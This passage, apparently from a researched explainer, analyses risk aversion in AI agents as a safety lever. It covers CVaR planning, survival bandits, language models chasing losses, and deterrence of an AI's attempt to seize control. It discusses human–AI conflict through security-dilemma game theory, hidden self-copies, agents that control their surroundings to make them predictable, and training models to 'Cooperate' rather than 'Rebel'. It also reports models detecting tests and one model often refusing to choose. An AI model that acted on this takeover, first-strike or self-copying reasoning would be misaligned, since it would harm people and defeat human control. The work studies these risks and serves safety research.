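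Thornley's proposal doesn't remove this objection to retraining, because the agent can still prefer one life to another of the same length. It might give up many paperclips to keep its goal, even if it would give up none to delay its shutdown.

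## Changes in risk-taking after losses

Most of the agents discussed so far make a single choice, but real agents act over many steps. Under some kinds of risk aversion, an agent ranks the same options differently after a loss. The best-studied example is CVaR, the average outcome in the worst fraction τ of cases.

Suppose a CVaR agent with τ = 0.1 starts a project that earns 50 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. If the project makes a loss, the agent can either take a sure 10 or accept a gamble with even odds of winning 100 or losing 60. Before starting, the agent plans what it would do after a loss.

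All the losses fall in the worst tenth of cases and make up half of it. The other half consists of some of the cases that earn 50. If the agent plans to take the sure 10, a loss leaves it at −90, and the worst tenth averages −20. If it plans to gamble, a loss leaves it at 0 or −160, for an average of −80. The worst tenth then averages −15, so gambling is the better plan.

Now suppose the loss happens and the agent recalculates. If it gambles, the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes are all lost gambles, so gambling has a CVaR of −160, while the sure 10 has a CVaR of −90. The agent therefore abandons its plan to gamble and takes the sure 10. This is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best by CVaR at the start may not be best by CVaR later.

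The conflict arises because the loss was unlikely. If the project failed 20% of the time, lost gambles alone would fill the worst tenth of outcomes, and the agent would plan from the beginning to take the sure 10. The best plan includes the gamble only if the chance of failure is below 11.25%. A CVaR agent that sticks to its plan is therefore cautious after setbacks it thought fairly likely and takes more risk after rare ones.

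### Holding the agent to its plan

The formula for CVaR from the first section, written for a return Z, is

CVaR(Z) = max over b of { b − (1/τ)E[(b − Z)⁺] },

where (b − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which Z falls below the threshold b, or 0 if it doesn't. The best b is the cut-off for the worst fraction τ of cases, which is 50 in the example. Planning to gamble gives an average shortfall of 0.05 × 130 = 6.5 and a CVaR of 50 − 65 = −15, as before.

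Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, use this formula to find the best plan. They fix b, find the policy with the smallest average shortfall, and then search for the best b. The agent doesn't have to remember its whole history. It needs to know only its current situation and the remaining gap g, which starts at b and changes with each reward r:

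g_next = g − r.

(If the agent discounts later rewards by γ, it also divides the result by γ.) *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains why the agent needs this running total. CVaR depends on the whole distribution of returns that were possible at the start, so to stay consistent with its first objective, the agent must know how its next action would have changed that distribution.

Once b is fixed, minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average of min(Z, b). The function min(Z, b) is the capped utility function from the discussion of satisficers, where an agent maximised the average of min(paperclips, 9). It rises in a straight line up to b and is flat above b.

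The agent is risk-neutral when it is so far below the threshold b that no available gain could reach it. Once it is far enough above b that no available loss could take it below b, it is indifferent to gains and losses. With b = 50 and 200 already earned, for example, it doesn't care whether it keeps everything or loses 150. It is risk-averse only near the threshold. Offered a choice between a certain gain of 10 and an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60, it gambles only if it is more than 80 below b.

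Losses can remove such an agent's caution, but they can't make it accept a gamble with a lower average than a sure alternative, because at τ = 1 CVaR is just the average and the agent is risk-neutral. Such agents are still commonly described as becoming risk-seeking after losses. For instance, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) uses "risk-seeking" for choices made at τ close to 1.

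### After a loss of 100

With b = 50 and 100 already lost, the gap is 150. Taking the sure 10 leaves a shortfall of 140. The gamble leaves a shortfall of 50 or 210, which averages 130. The committed agent gambles because the gamble gains 20 on average, which is more than the sure 10. It would refuse if the chance of winning fell below 43.75%, the point at which the gamble's average gain equals the sure 10.

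By contrast, an agent that only wants to maximise its chance of ending at zero or better gambles even at 30% odds, when the gamble loses 12 on average. The sure 10 would leave it at −90, which counts as failure, while winning the gamble would bring it to exactly zero. The agent is truly risk-seeking over return, since it gives up a sure gain for a gamble with a lower average.

| Agent | No losses yet | After losing 100 |
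|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 44% | 44% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 63% | 63% |
| Committed CVaR, b = 50 | 64% | 44% |
| Recomputed CVaR, τ = 0.1 | 94% | 94% |
| Maximises the chance of ending at zero or better | 100% | Any chance |

*Chance of winning 100 rather than losing 60 at which each agent gives up a sure 10*

The CARA agent's threshold stays the same because its choices don't depend on its wealth. The agent that recomputes CVaR also ignores past losses, because they lower every outcome equally. But it can't rely on itself to carry out its plans, whereas a CARA agent that plans what to do after a loss still wants to follow that plan once the loss has happened.

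### Three versions of CVaR

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compare the committed and recomputing agents with a nested version, which applies CVaR at every step to the CVaR of the next. Their companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), writes the nested value of rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on as

CVaR[R₀ + γCVaR[R₁ + γCVaR[R₂ + …]]].

The nested agent keeps to its plans because it already expects to be just as cautious later, but its caution compounds with each step. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent with τ = 0.1 can accept a certain loss of 4 or take a route that usually earns 2. The route has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5, which requires four unlucky events in a row, each with a 10% chance. At each stage, the nested agent considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, in which the next unlucky event happens. It therefore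 treats the loss of 5 as certain and accepts the loss of 4. Over many steps, such an agent can come close to a worst-case agent, which gains little from reducing a danger unless it eliminates it.

Gagne and Dayan also simulate the three agents on a small grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and earns 3 if it leaves on the right, loses 2 if it leaves on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom into lava. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At τ = 0.18, the nested agent heads straight for the left exit. The recomputing agent starts moving right but turns back if it slips. The committed agent keeps going right even on the bottom row, next to the lava, although it would have headed left if it had started there. At much higher or lower values of τ, the three agents behave more alike.

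Gagne and Dayan calculated the committed agent's route with a method that Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. The method tracks a changing risk level instead of the gap. In the project example, the level would start at 0.1 and rise to 1 after the loss. Because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, a computer can cover the range with a fine grid. Many later algorithms adopted the method, and researchers applied it to planning the movements of automated vehicles.

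*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method can choose the wrong policy no matter how fine the grid is. The method correctly calculates the CVaR of a fixed policy, but it can fail when searching for the best policy. It chooses an action separately for each risk level a state might have, and the resulting policy may not produce the risk levels for which those actions were right. Bäuerle and Ott's method does not have this flaw.

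Godbout and Durand show that the error can make a policy's calculated CVaR higher than its true CVaR, but never lower. A developer relying on the calculation could therefore think an agent is safer than it is. They also found a case in which agents that start at risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 reach the same state with the same current level, yet each needs a different action. No single rule based on the state and the current level can be right for all three, so Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level.

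Bäuerle and Ott's method has a practical drawback, which is that the agent gets no feedback until the end. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, instead reward each step by the amount it reduces the shortfall. Without discounting, this is

max(g, 0) − max(g − r, 0).

An agent 150 below its threshold gets full credit for a gain of 10, while an agent above the threshold gets none. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same kind of threshold to rewards learned from human feedback, so agents trained on people's judgements could respond to losses in the same way.

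Knowing that an agent is CVaR-averse isn't enough to predict how it will respond to a loss. According to Muni and colleagues, several popular methods that learn the whole distribution of returns optimise neither the committed nor the nested objective. Developers who use these methods would have to test what the agent does after a loss.

### Agents close to ruin

An agent may also change its behaviour because a further loss would force it to stop. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a "survival bandit", in which an agent repeatedly chooses among gambles that raise or lower its budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent must stop. The agent maximises its average total reward, so it has no built-in attitude to risk.

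The rule has two opposing effects. Stopping costs the agent everything it could have earned later, which makes it cautious. But the agent can't lose more than its remaining budget, so it ignores any part of a loss beyond that, which makes it bold. The balance depends on the budget and the number of rounds left:

- With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the option with the highest average reward. A reserve that covers the largest possible losses over all the remaining rounds is always enough.
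- With a small budget and many rounds left, it tends to choose whatever is most likely to keep it going.
- With a small budget and few rounds left, it tends to choose the option with the best upside and ignores how bad the downside is.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the last pattern risk-seeking but note that they don't use the term in its usual sense. The agent is risk-neutral over the reward it receives but risk-seeking over the full gains and losses, some of which fall on other people.

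In their example, an AI assistant's budget is a user's satisfaction, which stands at 10, and one round remains. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The moderate answer is better for the user, with an average gain of 7 compared with 4.5. But the assistant can lose only the 10 it has, so its own average gain is 8 from the moderate answer and 9 from the detailed one, and it gives the detailed answer.

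A larger penalty for the bad outcome would not help, because the assistant already ignores everything beyond the first 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that designers can instead raise the reward for a safer action, if it shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. Here, designers could reward the assistant for asking the user for more detail, which always leads to a neutral outcome. Giving the agent a longer future to care about can also help. By the same logic, an AI that expects people to replace it soon has less reason to be careful.

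Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a version of the problem. A player has $1 and three rounds. In each round, a silver coin pays $1 for certain, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal odds. Under the best strategy, the average final budget is $6.88 after starting with gold and $6.50 after starting with silver. The three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver. With ten rounds, silver is the better start, and every model chose it. The researchers present this as an informal check. Because the prompt told the models to maximise expected returns, the results show that they could find the incentive but don't show whether they would act on it unprompted.

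### Language models that chase losses

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models take more risk after losing. Six models, most of them small, started with $100 and played a slot machine that kept 10% of each bet on average. They could stop at any time. When the models chose their own bets, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss. It also rose by 28% after a win, so the models were not responding only to losses. With a fixed $10 bet, the share rose by 10% after a loss because the balance had shrunk.

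Being able to change the bet had the largest effect on bankruptcy. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when the researchers set a $70 bet, in 5% when it chose one bet and kept it, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet each round.

Neither a committed CVaR agent nor a CARA agent would play this game, because every bet loses money on average, but an agent trying to reach a target might. In a second game, prompting the models to set their own goals raised bankruptcies from about 19% to 36%, while telling them to maximise their reward made almost no difference. The models with goals also chose the most variable gamble more often, although it had the same average loss as the least variable one. An agent maximising its chance of reaching a distant target should do the same. Many of the models also raised their targets during play, which would keep them far enough from the target for risky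 bets to remain attractive. However, imitation of human gamblers could produce similar behaviour, and the experiments don't show that the models were calculating their chances of reaching a target.

### Deterrence after setbacks

These changes matter for an agent that is considering a drastic step, such as an attempt to seize control. Suppose cooperation pays a sure c, a failed attempt costs f, and success brings more than enough to close the agent's gap g. A committed CVaR agent compares a certain shortfall of g − c with a shortfall of g + f if it fails, so it makes the attempt when its chance of success is above

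p* = (c + f)/(g + f).

A prize larger than g is worth no more to the agent than g, much as utility is capped for the CARA agent that developers pay to cooperate. But g grows with every loss, which lowers the chance of success the agent needs. With b = 50, c = 10 and f = 200, the agent needs an 84% chance if it has lost nothing, 60% after losing 100, and only 17% after losing 1,000. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 needs about 88% in all three cases, and an agent that recomputes CVaR with τ = 0.1 needs about 90%.

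The committed agent planned from the start to make an attempt after a large enough loss, but tests run before any losses would only show it refusing.

A severe enough punishment still deters the agent. If the penalty for failure is 10,000, the agent that has lost 100 needs a 98.6% chance of success. But an agent near ruin may have nothing left for people to take. With f = 0, the agent that has lost 100 needs less than a 7% chance. A run of losses can therefore weaken deterrence both by widening the gap and by leaving the agent less to lose.

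CARA utility protects only against the widening gap. The AI in an earlier example was deterred partly by the prospect of losing its $200 in savings if its attempt failed. If an accident wiped out those savings, the AI would accept a lower chance of success. Developers could restore the deterrent by replacing the money.

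## States that expand for security

Long before AI, governments had to choose between living with a danger and trying to control its source. A state that wants only to be safe can arm itself or seize the territory from which an attack might come. But either step may frighten neighbours that would otherwise have left it alone. Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. In his account, groups that live side by side with no higher authority fear attack, so they gather power. This makes other groups less secure, and they gather power in turn.

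*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary objected that it would allow the German army to conquer Britain.

States also differ in how much they will give up for a little more safety, much as agents differ in risk aversion. According to Jervis, a state that values security above everything else reacts to small threats and builds up large forces, which alarms others. France did this after the First World War and may have increased German hostility in the 1920s. Britain demanded less security, and in the 1930s it tried to conciliate Hitler.

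### The stag hunt

Jervis uses a story from Rousseau to show how states that all want peace can fail to get it. Hunters who work together can trap a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Suppose two hunters each get 4 if both stay and 2 if both leave. If only one leaves, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both like sharing the stag best, so a hunter would leave only out of fear that the other will.

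Let t be the chance that the other hunter stays. Staying pays 4t on average, and leaving pays 3t + 2(1 − t). A risk-neutral hunter therefore stays if t is above 2/3, or about 67%. A hunter with square-root utility stays if

2t > √3·t + √2(1 − t),

which requires t to be above 84%. A worst-case hunter leaves unless the other is certain to stay, because leaving guarantees at least 2.

One cautious hunter can cause both to abandon the hunt. Suppose each thinks the other is 80% likely to stay. The cautious hunter, who has square-root utility, leaves. A risk-neutral partner would stay at those odds, but if it knows how cautious the other hunter is, it expects to be abandoned and leaves too.

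Jervis lists four changes to the payoffs that make cooperation more likely. The table shows what happens when each payoff changes by one unit.

| Change | Risk-neutral | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 84% |
| Being betrayed pays 1, not 0 | 50% | 61% |
| Betraying the other pays 2, not 3 | 50% | 71% |
| Mutual cooperation pays 5, not 4 | 50% | 74% |
| Mutual defection pays 1, not 2 | 50% | 79% |

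*Trust needed to cooperate*

The risk-neutral hunter responds equally to all four changes. The risk-averse hunter responds most to protection against betrayal, partly because square-root utility is very steep near zero. Jervis also thinks that the fear of being exploited is what most drives the security dilemma. States are usually hard to destroy, so they can wait to see what others do. But a hunter who will starve without food today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts the others.

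### Attack and defence

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to protect one's own. If it is, attack has the advantage, and a state that expects war has a reason to strike first. The second is whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and its neighbours can judge its intentions from what it builds.

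| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **They look the same** | Most dangerous: states that want only safety arm and strike like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure together |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; peaceful states get some warning | Safest: peaceful states need no offensive weapons |

Jervis thinks that most periods of history resemble the top right case. Attackers usually have to cross open ground or storm fortifications, but the armies that support a defence can also attack. The nuclear submarines of the 1970s came closer to the bottom right case. Their missiles could destroy cities in retaliation but were of little use against other submarines, so one side could build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

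In the top left case, expansion may be a state's only way to be safe. The state may then behave like a conqueror even if it would gladly trade the chance to expand for guaranteed security.

### Whether expansion makes a state safer

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, disagree about how often states are in that position. Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz, Charles Glaser and Jack Snyder think that expansion usually backfires, because other states join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them. Waltz argues that a state's first concern is to keep its position, and Glaser argues that cooperation is sometimes the best way to do that. Snyder blames much overexpansion on domestic groups that profit from it and persuade the public that it is necessary for security.

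John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argues that no state can be sure what others will want later or how much power will be enough, so the surest protection is to be the strongest state in the region, with no rival nearby. He adds that attackers often win, citing a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980 in which the side that started the war won 39.

Suppose a state that stays within its borders has a constant chance of conquest each year, and a bid for dominance has a 50% chance of ending the danger for good but otherwise destroys the state. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, the cautious state has a 61% chance of surviving a century, so it should not make the bid. If the risk is 1%, that chance falls to 37%, and the bid is better. Risk aversion makes no difference if survival is all that matters, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps counting paperclips.

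The record of past attackers doesn't show that a state can achieve dominance. If dominance requires winning three wars in a row, a state with a 60% chance of winning each has only about a 22% chance of achieving it. Expansion that falls short of dominance may also leave the state insecure. Britain took territory to protect the approaches to India and then had to protect that territory as well. Jervis quotes the politician Arthur Balfour's complaint that the "gateways are getting further and further away from India".

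### Germany before 1914

Before the First World War, Germany was on bad terms with both France and Russia. Jervis argues that even a Germany with no wish to expand would have had little choice but to adopt something like the Schlieffen Plan, which aimed to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia. But a Germany that could defeat its neighbours one at a time could also dominate Europe. France and Russia therefore had to support each other, which made Germany less secure.

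Germany's quick victories under Bismarck had persuaded most European leaders that attack had the advantage. By 1914 both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis concludes that if leaders had understood this, Germany could have held both frontiers with strong defences, and nobody would have gained by striking first.

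An anthology from Harvard's Belfer Center devotes a section to this argument. In it, Stephen Van Evera blames a "cult of the offensive" for the First World War, and Snyder looks at why military organisations favoured offensive plans. Scott Sagan objects that states needed such plans to protect their allies. If Russia had stayed behind its own defences, for example, France would have faced most of the German army alone. If Sagan is right, a better understanding of how trenches favoured defenders would not have been enough to keep every state safe.

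Historians also disagree about what German leaders wanted. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that they sought war to make Germany a world power. Gerhard Ritter replied that they acted mainly out of fear for the position of Germany and its ally Austria-Hungary. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility among the powers. Jervis considers the choice between ambition and fear partly misleading, because when attack seems to have the advantage, war looks like the best way both to gain power and to avoid losing it.

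More recently, the political scientist Keir Lieber has argued that German military leaders expected a long and costly war. If he is right, a mistaken belief in quick victory can't explain their decision, and offensive realism explains it better. Germany's defeat doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable, because a reasonable gamble can fail, and Mearsheimer points out that Germany came close to winning.

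### Japan before 1941

After conquering the Philippines, the United States could not defend them without a fleet that could also threaten Japan. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. Japan could still have taken the Philippines, but it could not have gone much further, and an American fleet would have had trouble reaching Japan. For some years, the agreement let both countries feel fairly secure.

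Japan depended on imports, and Jervis points out that no international authority could guarantee its supplies in wartime, which gave it a reason to control their sources in China and Southeast Asia. The historian Michael Barnhart traces Japan's expansion to army officers who had concluded from Germany's defeat in the First World War that Japan could not win a long war without its own raw materials. Saburo Ienaga puts more weight on militarism, political repression and contempt for China.

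Barnhart argues that the policy defeated itself, because the war in China used up materials and made Japan more dependent on imports, many of them American. In 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off the oil exports that made up most of Japan's supply. Japan could then either give up much of what it had conquered or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Seizing them would probably mean fighting the United States, whose forces in the Philippines could attack the shipping route.

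Defensive realists can explain how Japan got into this position, since each step towards self-sufficiency provoked more resistance, but the final decision is harder for them to explain. Mearsheimer regards it as very risky but not irrational, because the alternative was also bad. Japan had become like the agents near ruin in the previous section, which take risks because caution no longer protects them much.

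### People and AI as rivals

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to people and a misaligned AI of roughly human ability. Each side can ignore the other or attack it. People's attacks can include shutting the AI down or retraining it, while the AI's attack aims to disempower people permanently. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

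This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is better whatever the other side does. Neither trust nor risk aversion changes this, because any increasing utility function ranks 5,000 above 3,000 and 1,000 above 0. The result depends on an attacker gaining a lot. If attacking alone paid 2,500 instead of 5,000, the game would be a stag hunt. A risk-neutral side would then cooperate if its trust exceeded 67%, and a side with square-root utility would need trust above 87%.

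Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation but focus on the prisoner's dilemma because it is the hardest to escape. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a stag hunt with a peaceful outcome and a violent one, but finds that only the violent outcome remains if the AI's incentive to fight is strong enough.

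Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, to make peace more valuable. Many small trades could then be worth more to both sides than a single attack. Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. But he warns that trade rarely prevents war by itself, noting that the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before they fought.

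Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that because war destroys things both sides want, some bargain should be better for both. Suppose they are fighting over resources worth 100, a war would destroy 20, and the winner would take the rest. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, a risk-neutral side would accept any share above 40. A risk-averse side with square-root utility would accept any share above 20, so risk aversion leaves more room for agreement.

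Risk aversion also makes agreement easier when the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, risk-neutral sides both demand at least 56, and no division can satisfy both. Sides with square-root utility each demand at least 39.2, so they can still agree. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may analyse information very differently.

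Risk aversion is much less useful when power is shifting, which Goldstein also expects. Suppose people have a 50% chance of winning now but only 10% next year, nearly everything at stake lies in the future, and the AI can't commit to restraint. Next year, the AI would need to offer risk-neutral people only 8, and people with square-root utility only 0.8. Fighting now is worth 40 to the risk-neutral people and 20 to the others, so both would fight.

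*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar danger between states developing AI. Governments can't count AI capabilities as easily as aircraft and missiles, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could give one state a sudden lead. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They see little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, but think China might start if Americans keep acting as though it already were.

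### Where the comparison fails

The security dilemma explains conflict between parties that would be content if they were safe, but some rivals have incompatible aims. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being surprised that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. A misaligned AI may likewise want resources that people need, and an AI company would want to replace it even if it were harmless, because a better-aligned system would be more useful. Reassurance would not remove either motive.

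An AI may also have more to gain and more to lose than a state. Mearsheimer thinks that oceans make global dominance almost impossible for a state, so even a successful conqueror still has rivals. An AI powerful enough to disempower everyone could remove all its rivals, and expansion would then make it nearly certain of its security. An AI under human control can also lose everything at once if people delete it, whereas few states disappear after one defeat. The philosopher Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that when an AI and humanity are each vulnerable to the other, attempts to keep the AI under control could cause the war they are meant to prevent.

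An AI that could copy itself would be less vulnerable and have less reason to strike first, because hidden copies could protect it as submarines protect a nuclear deterrent. But people could not tell whether the copies were a precaution or preparation for an attack, so copying would probably alarm them. Copies also make it harder to say how many parties there are. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies with identical goals could act as one, with no security dilemma among themselves. Goldstein adds that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, which would make it harder to agree on limits like those states sometimes observe in war.

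People may be able to inspect an AI's internal workings, which no state can do to a rival's leaders. Jervis argues that inspection helps when each side is willing to cooperate if the other will. Suppose people in the original stag hunt think there is a 70% chance that an AI will cooperate. If an inspection would catch 80% of planned betrayals and raise no false alarms, a clean result raises their estimate to 92%, which is high enough even for people with square-root utility to cooperate. If it would catch only 20%, a clean result raises the estimate to about 74%, which is too low for them. The lower detection rate may be more realistic for now. Goldstein considers AI systems hard to interpret, and Rendall and colleagues note that advanced models can often detect when someone is testing them.

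Inspection would also work in only one direction, because the AI could not examine people's intentions in the same way. If its trust in people stayed at 70%, an AI with square-root utility would still defect. People who knew this would have a reason to defect first, even after a perfect inspection had found no plan to betray them.

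## Experiments on surprise-minimising agents and risk-averse language models

Historians still disagree about whether Germany and Japan expanded out of fear or ambition. Researchers can choose an artificial agent's motive by training it to avoid unpredictability or risk, and then observe what it does.

### Agents rewarded for predictable surroundings

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents that had no task at all. At each step, an agent received the reward

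r = log p(s),

where s is the state it had just reached and p is a probability model of the states it had seen so far in that episode. Familiar states therefore earn more than unusual ones. The agent can also see how the model is changing, so it can learn to accept some unfamiliar states now if they lead to a long run of familiar ones later.

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disorderly if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, new blocks pile up. In two levels of the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot slides towards a cliff, stands on a moving treadmill or has objects thrown at it. The researchers counted deaths and cleared rows in Tetris, damage in Doom, and the share of episodes in which the robot stayed upright. With no reward for any of these measures, the agents learned to clear rows, shoot enemies and balance at the edge of the cliff.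 In a maze with pursuers, they accepted some surprise at first, going through doors that moved from one episode to the next, to reach a room that the pursuers couldn't enter.

The same reward can supplement an ordinary one. Berseth and colleagues found that the combination sped up learning. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it, with a weight of about 0.12, to the reward in a simulated energy-management task, and energy use became steadier.

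These agents did well because order and success went together. A Tetris board that stays nearly empty is both predictable and safe. But predictability is a different goal from avoiding bad outcomes, as the hazard gamble from the first section shows. If an event has probability p, its average surprise is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Expected surprise is 0.33 nats whether the chance of getting nothing is 10% or 90%. An agent that cared only about minimising surprise would be indifferent between making the loss certain and ruling it out. If the loss was already likely, making it certain might be easier.

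A surprise-minimising agent also gains from reducing uncertainty without eliminating it. Cutting the 10% chance to 5% removes 39% of the surprise, and cutting it to 0.1% removes 98%. An extremely risk-averse CARA agent would put little value on either reduction.

### Hiding from change and stopping it

An agent that can see only part of the world can avoid surprises just by looking away. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a small world with two rooms, one empty and one containing two moving particles. The agent sees only the area around it and can "tag" a particle in view to stop it permanently.

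The researchers compared three objectives:

- An agent that minimised surprise in what it observed often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.
- An agent that minimised its uncertainty about where things were found the particles and watched them, but didn't stop them.
- An agent with the researchers' own objective found the particles and stopped them.

Their objective uses the agent's beliefs about the whole world, including the parts it can't see. It averages these beliefs over the episode and rewards the agent for keeping the average concentrated on a few states. This penalises change as well as uncertainty. Suppose a particle moves around four squares in a fixed order that the agent knows. The agent is never uncertain about its position, so the second objective gives no reason to interfere. But the particle spends a quarter of its time on each square, so the third objective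 still rewards stopping it.

This is the clearest experimental case of an agent taking control of other things to make its world more predictable. It is also limited, because Rhinehart and colleagues designed the objective to produce control and let the agent stop the particles every time, without penalty. The particles did not resist or retaliate. The researchers also trained a separate exploration policy to seek out whatever the agent's model predicted badly, because without it an agent might never learn that there was anything to control.

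The objective makes no distinction between people and particles. In the researchers' illustration, an agent in a field fences in a wandering goat only because the goat's movements make the world harder to predict.

### How risk-averse language models are

Developers don't train language models to minimise surprise, so any preference for certainty in these models must have another source. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured language models' attitudes to risk in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. In one test, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The guaranteed amount at which the model switches between the gamble and the sure payment is its certainty equivalent.

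GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. A risk-neutral model that accepts 10 sure tokens but refuses 9 would score about 9.5, so GPT-5.6 is almost exactly risk-neutral. The trend was less regular among smaller models, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were within half a token of neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models behave this way because they more often calculate each option's average payoff and choose the option with the higher one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so almost whatever the stakes, and largely ignored legal and moral details in the scenarios.

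Claude Opus 5 is an exception. It was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more extreme still and often refused to choose. Opus 5 was also the least consistent of four leading models when the researchers varied details that should not matter. Its certainty equivalent shifted by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, while the other three did not shift at all. (The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so higher numbers mean less stability.)

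Even Opus 5 is far less risk-averse than Forethought's payment scheme requires. An agent with α = 0.01 would value a coin flip between $10 million and nothing at $69. Opus 5 showed a risk premium of roughly 15% at such stakes, which implies that it would value the same flip in the millions of dollars.

By contrast, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk, and prompting did not remove the effect. The two findings are compatible if ethical training makes models more cautious while better reasoning pushes them towards calculating averages. In that case, a model's attitude to risk would be a by-product of training for other things.

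Mikaelson and colleagues tested only gambles with even odds, although they note that small chances of extreme outcomes matter more for safety. They also warn that a model's answers about gambles may not predict whether it would cheat or break rules when acting on its own.

### Training on small gambles

If models are not risk-averse enough by default, developers could train them to be. But an advanced AI might recognise that a gamble is pretend, so the training might have to use real money. Developers can only offer real gambles for small sums, so the risk aversion they teach would have to generalise to enormous ones.

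In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested whether risk aversion trained on small stakes carries over to much larger ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes up to $100, aiming for CARA utility with α = 0.01. They then asked it to imagine being an AI with its own bank account and a choice between a likely modest payment and a less likely but astronomical one. The results label these options "Cooperate" and "Rebel", but the model did not see the labels.

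Before training, the model cooperated in about 2% of these cases. Training it on worked answers raised the rate to about 70%, whether or not some of those answers involved exactly tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the rate to 52%. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs, raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues also report in a workshop abstract that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models but better on Llama.

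A separate model trained to grade answers preferred risk-averse reasoning to the alternatives 99.6% of the time. Recognising risk-averse reasoning was evidently much easier than producing it.

The jump from 2% to 70% shows that what a model learns from small gambles can carry over to stakes almost 100 orders of magnitude higher. But 70% is too low for a safeguard. If a model's choices were independent, it would have less than a 3% chance of getting through ten such decisions without rebelling. To have a 99% chance of getting through 100, it would need to cooperate 99.99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe. In the online discussion of the Forethought report, one of its authors is also not confident that risk aversion would carry over this far in a badly misaligned model.

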